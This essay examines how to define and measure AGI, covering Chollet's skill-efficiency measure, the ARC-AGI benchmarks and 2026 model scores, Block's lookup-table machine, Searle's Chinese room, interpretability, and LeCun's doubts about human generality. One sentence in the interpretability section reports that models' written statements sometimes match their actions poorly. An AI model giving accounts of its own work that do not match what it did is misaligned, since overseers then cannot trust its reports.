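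Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength, such as a long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), to cover for a weakness. They regard stored conversations as a workaround of this kind for missing memory, and web search can similarly cover for unreliable recall. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality.

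They accept some added parts, and suggest that long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as the model gains experience. The dispute is therefore partly about whether stored text can serve as memory.

An office assistant who forgets everything overnight but keeps a detailed notebook can say what a client ordered last Tuesday, just as an assistant with an ordinary memory can. If the job involves nothing harder, the notebook is as good as a memory, and taking it away for the test would be silly.

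Suppose a new contract contradicts something the client mentioned in March. The first assistant may remember the remark while reading the contract. The second has to either suspect a conflict and check the notes for it, or reread the whole notebook, which takes longer every month. A notebook is also a poor substitute for practice, since notes on a hundred negotiations won't make someone a skilled negotiator.

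Burnell and colleagues' approach is therefore right for judging what a product can do now, including the harm it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument when someone claims that a system's memory is as good as a person's, because a short test could miss the difference. Testers could look for that difference without banning the notebook, by giving the system and a group of people, all with their own notes, the same work for a day, a month and a year. If the system fell behind after a month, that would show it had been using its notes to make up for a missing memory, but if it kept up for the whole year, it would be hard to say what ability it lacked.

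## Should the speed of learning count rather than performance?

A system may match people on a test because it learns as well as they do, or because its developers gave it far more practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that AI researchers had long rewarded practice and mistaken it for intelligence. He wanted tests to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

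### How to buy a skill

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill at a known task in two ways, one of which is to build in knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using methods its engineers had designed for chess, and those methods were useful only for similar board games.

The other way is to supply huge amounts of practice. OpenAI Five beat top human players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions within days found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

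Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would probably play badly if someone changed the rules.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because people aren't born knowing chess and can't practise it for 45,000 years. A person who plays well must have learned efficiently.

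### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

Scope is the range of tasks used to judge the system. Chollet doesn't believe any intelligence works on every possible problem. People, for instance, are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple program at finding the longest route. He therefore thinks human tasks are the only scope researchers can sensibly use at present.

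Priors are whatever the system knows about a task before it starts learning. Experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. Repeating a lesson adds to this total only if the system hasn't yet understood it, so a slow learner's total is higher. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system can't get from its training. It is zero if the simplest program that does well in training also passes the final test.

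Chollet expresses all these quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Leaving out the weights for the value of the task, the skill level and the chance of success, a system's score on one task is:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn a card game. Each starts with 20% of what a good player needs to know, the lessons contain another 30%, and the system must work out the remaining half. Chollet's measure divides the part a system works out by the sum of its starting knowledge and its experience. The first system learns each lesson the first time, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs every lesson six times, so its experience is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 and it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. They end up equally good at the game, but the first system scores four times as high.

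Nobody can calculate these figures for a real AI system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. In practice, Chollet advises comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, setting a skill level they can all reach, and seeing which needs the least experience to get there.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in the same paper. The puzzles use no words or symbols. Solvers need only the kind of knowledge that some psychologists think infants are born with, such as knowing that objects persist, that some things act with goals, and how to compare small numbers and simple shapes.

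A puzzle of this kind might show three pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair contains several scattered shapes, and the second contains only the largest one, cropped to its edges. The solver then gets a new grid of shapes and has to draw the grid that goes with it, choosing its height and width. Practising this rule wouldn't help much with the next puzzle, which has a different one.

Chollet expected a typical person to solve most of the evaluation puzzles, and LeGris and colleagues later found that people solved 64% on average. The winning program in a 2020 contest, which tried combinations of hand-written operations, scored only about 20%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a great deal of computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

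The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles. The foundation tested them on more than 400 people and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, gives the average person's score as 60%. AI models passed that score within about a year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026.

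The foundation suspects that developers achieved some of this progress by training models on large numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps without meaning to. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could work. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the answers, and its developers then train it on the successful attempts, potentially millions of them. The paper also reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, described the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This strongly suggests that the model's training included plenty of ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that data raised the score.

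ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a pointer. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to find out what moves, bump into things to learn which are dangerous, and work out what finishes a level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 13 people who tried it, nine completed every level.

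The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. It tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game once. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A game qualified only if at least two people completed it.

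### Counting moves

An AI system's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with people. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. The baseline is divided by the system's count, and the result is squared to give the score for the level. If people needed 10 moves and the system needed 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25%. A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115%, which can make up for a weaker level in the same game. The foundation stops a run at five times the human baseline, when completing the level would earn only 4%.

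Later levels have larger weights. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches people on three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as people do scores 25%. The scoring therefore rewards quick understanding over persistence, as it should under Chollet's theory.

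The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it counts a game once two people have finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures for the 25 public games that add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

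The forum post *momom2's Shortform* called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to produce the result. This criticism of the headline is fair, because the figure for people counts games that somebody finished, while the figure for AI is an efficiency score. But the gap in March between 48% and less than 1% was still huge. The larger problem is that a score of 100% represents the typical *successful* player on every level, which is far above the average person.

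### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

These are some of the main results on the foundation's semi-private games, the set it uses to test commercial models:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
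| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. Mowshowitz (2026) gives both figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and the 79% for Fable 5.2 in another November post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The foundation's results page lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, which must be the adapted one if the standard score was 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.1% the same month, so three companies now have models close to the maximum.

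ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level, using 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it could finish a game.

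### What the adapted harness kept

Language models usually reason in private before they reply. The standard harness discarded that reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest moves too.

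OpenAI's own setup kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The foundation then added an adapted harness of this kind, called the Provider Adapter, and now reports both scores.

GPT-6 Astra gained more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from extra thinking. It scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapted harness contains no advice about the games and only lets the model keep its own earlier work, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far.

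Some harnesses do add outside help. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while working with a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers' strategies suited only the first game, so the 97.1% partly reflects their work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet makes the same distinction, ruling out harnesses made for the test but accepting general settings available to every customer.

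The adapted score is the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The foundation still believes that a future AGI should manage on the standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down. That skill is useful to test, but no human tester had to rely on it. Neither score shows whether a model would remember the game a week later, which matters to those who require lasting memory for AGI.

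### What a full score proves

When the foundation released its human data in April 2026, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later GPT-6 Astra had closed the gap, but the foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It had warned from the start that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

These statements are consistent. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't learn one set of easy games falls short of this definition, but success at 135 games is only weak evidence that it can learn skills those games don't test. The foundation points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Gary Marcus made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found the result impressive but thought the key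 question was how robust the model's ability would be elsewhere.

Chollet has also proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on any particular test. In his report on o3 for ARC Prize, he wrote that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A company can't train for this criterion as it can for a published benchmark, because critics can always come up with new tasks. Taken literally, the criterion also includes physical chores such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

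Its weakness is that no one can confirm that it has been met. A failed search might mean there are no such tasks left, or that the searchers lacked imagination. How long each test lasts is some indication, though. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. The foundation says it is now looking at how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so the foundation may be running short of simple games that AI can't learn.

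### The practice that nobody counts

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet. He would expect it to be more compact than a person and to learn better after having "read far less than us". ARC-AGI-3 can't measure this kind of inefficiency, because it starts counting at the first move of the game. It also doesn't measure computing power, which Bach complained about too. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

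Chollet's original measure would count some of a model's training against it, because anything the model has learned that is relevant to a game belongs under priors, and larger priors lower its score. In 2019 he wrote that AI systems with more built-in knowledge than people shouldn't take this kind of test. If training data counts as built-in knowledge, that rule would exclude every large language model. The foundation instead tries to make the games so unfamiliar that earlier learning is of little use, though a company could still have trained its model on thousands of games like the public ones.

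Human players also start with prior knowledge. Evolution gave them a sense of objects and space, and an adult has had decades of practice with both, often including video games. Chollet replies that evolution can pass on only a little information, about things that stay the same over very long periods, and that other species share most of it. This is a good answer about evolution, but it doesn't address what people learn from childhood on. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar pictures, but an adult still knows that games have levels and that pressing a key probably moves something.

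Even with childhood included, people need far less text than large models do. Someone who read for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 330 million words in 30 years, while developers train large models on trillions. Counting everything a person sees and hears would narrow the gap, but there is no agreed way to convert sights and sounds into a number of words.

Whether the training should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A scientist who wants to know whether a machine's method of learning is as good as the brain's has to count it, and for that purpose Bach's objection is strong. An employer who wants to know how quickly a system will learn an unfamiliar job has no more reason to count its training than to mark down an applicant for having read a lot. The foundation's definition of AGI is closer to the employer's question, because adults also use what they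 already know when they learn something new.

### Learning is not enough

Speed of learning can't entirely replace performance. A system that could do every existing job perfectly from the start, but couldn't learn anything new, would score near zero on Chollet's measure because nothing would be left for it to work out. It would still put most people out of work, and a patient would rather have it as a surgeon than a beginner who learns quickly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, offers a sensible middle position. One speaker doubts that intelligence reduces entirely to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

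The factory-made expert would struggle when the jobs changed. Its performance today could not be used to predict how it would handle a new disease or a new tax law, whereas a fast learner would eventually cope with both. A definition meant to predict the effects of AI over several years therefore needs a measure of both learning and current skill.

Chollet's approach sets both a quantitative and a qualitative threshold. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a system makes with a human baseline, and it has a definite pass mark. The qualitative threshold is that the tasks must be new to the system. Otherwise the score is meaningless, and whether the tasks were new can't be determined from the score. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people made, without learning anything.

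## Does it matter how the system works inside?

A program that replays recorded moves can get full marks on ARC-AGI-3's public games, and most people would dismiss the score once they knew how the program worked. Whether inner workings should matter is less clear when a system also does well on tasks whose solutions nobody could have recorded. Morris and colleagues would judge such a system by its results alone. Others would also require it to have a certain kind of memory, a model of the world or a particular overall architecture.

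### The case for judging by results

Morris and colleagues think a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. The system need not be conscious or think the way people do. Their reasons are largely practical. Researchers can measure what a system does, but they have no agreed method for detecting consciousness. The effects on society also depend on what the system does. For example, a company that replaces its translators with a program saves the same amount of money whether or not the program understands the languages it translates.

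People judge each other by behaviour too. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view meant only the machine itself could know whether it was thinking. He said the same would be true of other people, but that instead of arguing about it we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

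A few rehearsed answers would not have satisfied Turing, who compared his game to an oral exam that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks about the witness's sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and whether "a spring day" would do as well or better. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that a winter's day would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Memorising a poem would not prepare anyone for many questions like these.

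Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a cautious version of Turing's view. They would assume that something has a mind of some sort if it converses coherently and knows about many topics, unless there is a special reason to think that appearances are misleading. A discovery about how the machine works could be such a reason.

### A machine that looks up every answer

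Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is huge but finite, so a team of programmers could, in principle, list all those in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

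The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply before the conversation began. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he can play chess.

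Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out only some processes, such as looking up stored replies. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us, even if their minds worked very differently, and he thinks a machine could have intelligence of its own if its makers gave it general ways to learn and solve problems.

### Could anyone build it?

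A text of 1,000 characters takes about a minute to say. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ such texts, or about 10¹⁴³¹. Most are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones is still enormous. Block estimated that an hour's test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) worked out how long a conversation a machine could handle by looking up its replies in a table of all plausible conversations. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each character. Shieber put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁶⁴. The table would therefore exceed that capacity at around 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits,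 the limit would be under five minutes.

A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), also allowed for the time signals take to cross such a huge machine, which reduced the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds in a Turing test.

Block had expected this objection. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies, then even an imaginary machine that has the capacity without the intelligence proves the definition wrong. Anyone who adds to the definition that the machine mustn't need exponentially growing storage has accepted Block's point, because that is a condition on its inner workings.

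Shieber agrees that Block is right in principle, but defends Turing's game as a test of real machines. He also has to explain how a limited number of conversations can show what a system would do in all the others. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling at least three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random is less than e^(−*k*/16). This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So a real machine that does well in many random conversations almost certainly has a broad ability, and that ability can't all come from a table.

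This defence works for open conversation but not for a fixed benchmark. The answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each take up 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. It is therefore physically possible for a model that has seen the answers to be a version of Block's machine for that benchmark.

Block also suggested that a small stock of recorded conversations plus some simple tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble during a long test. ELIZA, which uses only tricks, fooled some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

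Some researchers would build Block's point into the measure of intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) scores a lookup table by dividing the logarithm of its number of entries by its total storage in bits. A table for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so its score is practically zero however convincing its answers are. Someone who sees only the conversation can't calculate this score, because it depends on how much storage the table uses.

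### Understanding and consciousness

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is a similar thought experiment with a more ambitious conclusion. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives notes in Chinese, and uses a rule book to choose which symbols to send back. The replies convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand the symbols it processes either.

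If Searle's argument works, it applies to every program, whereas Block's applies only to very simple ones. Block rejects Searle's general conclusion and thinks that some systems of this kind are intelligent. A common reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system, so the person's ignorance doesn't show that the whole room lacks understanding.

A definition of AGI can avoid much of this dispute by separating two meanings of "understanding". One is the conscious experience of grasping something, which nobody knows how to detect in a machine. The other is a grasp of how things are connected, which lets someone handle new situations and work out what would have happened if things had been different. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the word in roughly the second sense. This kind of understanding matters to anyone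 who cares about capabilities, because a system without it would fail at unfamiliar tasks.

Consciousness is easier to leave out of the definition. It may matter a great deal for how we should treat a machine, but a system could presumably do a person's work without it. Even Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who want to define intelligence by its inner workings, designed their requirements not to depend on whether the system has experiences.

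### What the structural requirements ask for

Several researchers have proposed structural requirements that are more specific than "not a lookup table".

**Learning that lasts after training**
Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories, and Morris and colleagues regard the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. Subasioglu and Subasioglu are stricter about structure and require that a system be able to revise one piece of its knowledge without retraining. If a hospital changes its dosing rule for a drug, a nurse can remember the change and gradually learn how it affects other treatments, but a system without lasting learning needs a reminder every time.

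Subasioglu and Subasioglu conclude that leading language models still lack this ability. Looking up a document gives a model more information but doesn't change how its own knowledge is organised. In practice, notes and search can hide much of this weakness, at least for a while.

**A model of the world for planning.** The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a machine needs an internal model that predicts the results of its possible actions, so that it can compare plans before acting. Without one, a delivery robot that found the lift out of order might keep pressing the button because it knew only the plans it had practised.

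The best systems of late 2026 probably have something of this kind. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and usually finished the levels in fewer moves than people, which would be very difficult without predicting what each move would do. But those games take place on a small grid with fixed rules, so they don't show that the model can predict what will happen in a kitchen.

**Adaptation with limited resources.** Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has worked on AGI since the 1990s, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, and describes an AGI as an artificial scientist. Wang's definition excludes Block's machine, an extreme case that needs nearly unlimited storage and never adapts. It would also exclude a more realistic system, such as an automated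 emergency dispatcher that couldn't send an ambulance until it had all the facts.

Today's language models partly meet this requirement. They answer new questions with incomplete information and finite computing power, and they can adapt during a session. But they lose much of what they learn when the session ends, and training them takes vast resources. Wang's definition, like Chollet's measure, leaves room for argument about how much of that training to count.

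### A whole architecture

Subasioglu and Subasioglu ask for the most. They propose five components, based on research into human thinking, and give an example of how a system might fail without each one. They also judge whether a leading language model that handles several kinds of input has it:

| Component | Example of a failure without it | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Senses that share one representation, at least one of them learned through action | Describes "heavy" perfectly but can't see why a large hollow object is easier to lift than a small dense one | No |
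| Basic drives that give rise to its own goals | Stops exploring when the external reward runs out | No |
| An organised model of the world that it can revise | Learns to saw wood but doesn't realise that it shouldn't saw fabric | No |
| Specialised parts that influence each other | Recognises a bouncing ball and the sound of a drum but misses that the ball is hitting the drum | Partly |
| Central control that monitors its own thinking | Makes up a medical diagnosis without mentioning any doubt | Partly |

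The verdicts come from published descriptions of the systems, not from new tests. Some of the examples don't fit the verdicts well. Leading chatbots can easily explain why a big empty box is lighter than a small block of lead, or why a saw is the wrong tool for a shirt, although they supposedly lack the components these answers depend on. A robot might still get such things wrong when acting.

A system's level is the number of components it has, from zero to five. Subasioglu and Subasioglu put the leading language model at level 1 at most. Their own rules seem to put it at level 0, because each of the two components it partly has counts only alongside another that it lacks. Soar and LIDA, two systems from an older tradition of modelling human thought, reach level 3.

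Subasioglu and Subasioglu admit that Soar can do much less than a modern language model. They see this as evidence that a system's architecture is no longer a guide to its capability. It is also a good reason not to use their scale to decide whether AGI has arrived, at least for people who want to know about jobs or dangers. The scale could be useful to scientists who want to build a mind like ours.

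Critics also object that a definition based on performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. That is true, but it's not clear why a definition should. Defining a vaccine as something that protects against a disease doesn't explain how to make one, but this definition has the advantage of not ruling out new methods that work.

### Only one black box?

Chen and his co-authors claimed in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, based on what language models can do. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in the same journal, Vannacci (2026) objects that they treat people and models as comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, and we have no rival explanation for it. But people built language models, and we know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction (tokens are words or parts of words). Vannacci thinks this explains their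 behaviour without any need for intelligence, so to establish AGI, one would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, since a person's test score is a better guide to their other abilities than a machine's is. Block's example shows that knowing how a machine works can also give us reason to reject the claim that it is intelligent.

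"It predicts the next token" describes what developers train a model to do. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this reveals little about how the model does it. For example, some networks first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begin to get new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, as if it had swapped a long list of answers for a rule. The training goal is the same throughout, so we can't tell from it whether the network is using memorised answers or a rule.

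Vannacci's standard for establishing AGI would also be impossible to meet. A complete account of how any machine works would explain everything the machine does, including anything intelligent. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, the same standard would imply that people weren't intelligent either. The useful question is whether the mechanism can handle new problems.

The philosopher Edward Feser objects to Chen and his co-authors on different grounds, arguing that one has to define intelligence before testing for it. This is a fair warning about benchmarks, since a high score can't show by itself that a test measures intelligence. But people often measure things before they can define them well. Thermometers were useful long before physicists knew what temperature was, partly because everyone agreed that boiling water was hotter than ice.

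We can also reject a bad definition without having a better one. Block says that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could dismiss it without knowing exactly what life is. Feser's point is stronger against someone who claims that a machine *is* intelligent. However, a definition of intelligence might not settle much, because people would choose different ones. Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept that their own definition is a stipulation, and suspect that rival definitions often answer different questions.

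### If structure matters, wouldn't it show?

There is a simple argument against every structural requirement, such as the requirement that an AGI have a model of the world. If having one affects what a system can do, a good enough test of behaviour will reveal the difference, and the definition can require that behaviour instead. If having one could never affect what a system does, it's hard to see why an AGI should need it.

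Subasioglu and Subasioglu partly accept this, because their tests look at behaviour. They argue that passing the tests is a sign of structure, since no system could revise a single piece of knowledge without retraining unless its knowledge were organised in the right way. But if so, a definition could require only the ability to revise knowledge and let engineers decide how to organise it.

The best reply is that nobody can test every case, and a system's structure is evidence about the untested ones. If a system passes *n* random tests without failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 perfect results, it might still fail one time in a hundred. To show that it fails less than once in a million, a tester would need about three million tests. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible load either, so they inspect the steel.

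More tests won't help if they are the wrong kind. Shieber's calculation assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of all the conversations that matter. A one-day trial of an office assistant is not a random sample of its first two years at work. If we know that the assistant can't store new memories, we have good reason to expect trouble later even if the trial goes perfectly.

Knowing how a system works inside can also count in its favour. Language models used to be bad at counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", which made them seem unable to count. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. The mistake then reflects how the model receives text more than how well it counts. It suggests that the model will also struggle with some spelling puzzles, but it is weak evidence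 about whether the model can count apples.

Ideas about a system's structure can also help people design better tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) compares language models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's unconscious movements. A behavioural test showed this, because he couldn't answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. But nobody would have thought of that test without suspecting that he was taking cues from the questioner.

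This reply justifies looking inside a system, but not making a structural property part of the definition. A system's lack of lasting memory is a good reason to test it on long projects, but shouldn't disqualify it if it does them as well as people.

### What researchers can see inside

Interpretability researchers try to learn what the numbers inside a model do. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "feature", or pattern of activity, that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. After the researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

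The last step matters most because it shows that the feature affects what the model does and isn't just a side effect. Researchers could investigate a disputed ability the same way. They could find the features a model uses to plan its moves in a test game, switch them off, and see whether its planning also gets worse in a warehouse simulation. If it did, success in the game would be better evidence that the model can plan in the warehouse. If it didn't, the model probably plans some other way there, and success in the game would be weaker evidence.

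Asking a model how it works is a poor substitute for examining it internally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' written statements sometimes match their actions poorly. Direct evidence from inside the model could help resolve such conflicts.

Interpretability can't yet provide a structural test for AGI. Beckmann and Queloz describe a field with many intriguing results but little agreement on its basic concepts and methods. Features are also spread across many artificial neurons, each of which serves other features too. For this reason, Subasioglu and Subasioglu no longer insist that each of their components be a separate module. They would accept a component if switching off or altering the features responsible for it changed the behaviour it is supposed to produce. Morris and colleagues focus on capabilities, but they allow that interpretability may one day make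 it possible to measure processes, and that future definitions of AGI might use such measures.

Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that a single model can contain general rules alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts. It might use a sound method for one calculation and a shortcut for the next, so finding a sophisticated mechanism would not be enough. Researchers would also have to check which method the model uses on the tasks that matter.

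## Would a yardstick without people be better?

Researchers who look inside a model mostly look for abilities that people have, such as planning or lasting memory. Yann LeCun thinks people are a bad example of general intelligence. In a December 2025 podcast, covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "general intelligence" really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Majumdar objected that "human" is too vague a standard, but LeCun's objection would apply even if everyone agreed on which people to test.

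### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, develop the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. Walking feels easy to people and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier for computers. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

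Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are far from the best possible chess players, but not that people are narrow. A decathlete who would lose most events to specialists is still an all-round athlete. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports a similar argument from researchers who disagree with LeCun, that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with calculators.

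LeCun's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that people seem general to themselves because they are good at the problems they can imagine, and there are many problems they can't imagine. People also wrote all the lists of abilities that researchers use to test AI, so those lists would leave out any kind of problem that nobody can imagine.

Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis considers the brain an approximation of a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He says such a system can, in principle, learn anything computable. He accepts that a finite system has to specialise to some degree, but finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess.

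Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but they mainly object that real people have limited time, memory and attention. For example, someone with enough paper could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and play as well as the computer, but a billion steps at one per second would take about 32 years. A computer can do that many in a second or less.

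Memory is an even tighter limit. A rule could give a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers, so writing down a rule with no pattern takes about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. Almost all of the possible rules have no pattern, so no person could learn more than a tiny fraction of them.

No machine could either, so this sense of "general" can't distinguish one system from another. Hassabis's sense has the opposite problem of covering too much, because even an old laptop is an approximate Turing machine. When people call a system general, they usually mean that it can do far more than a calculator, not that it can do everything, and humans are general in that sense.

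### A goal beyond human ability

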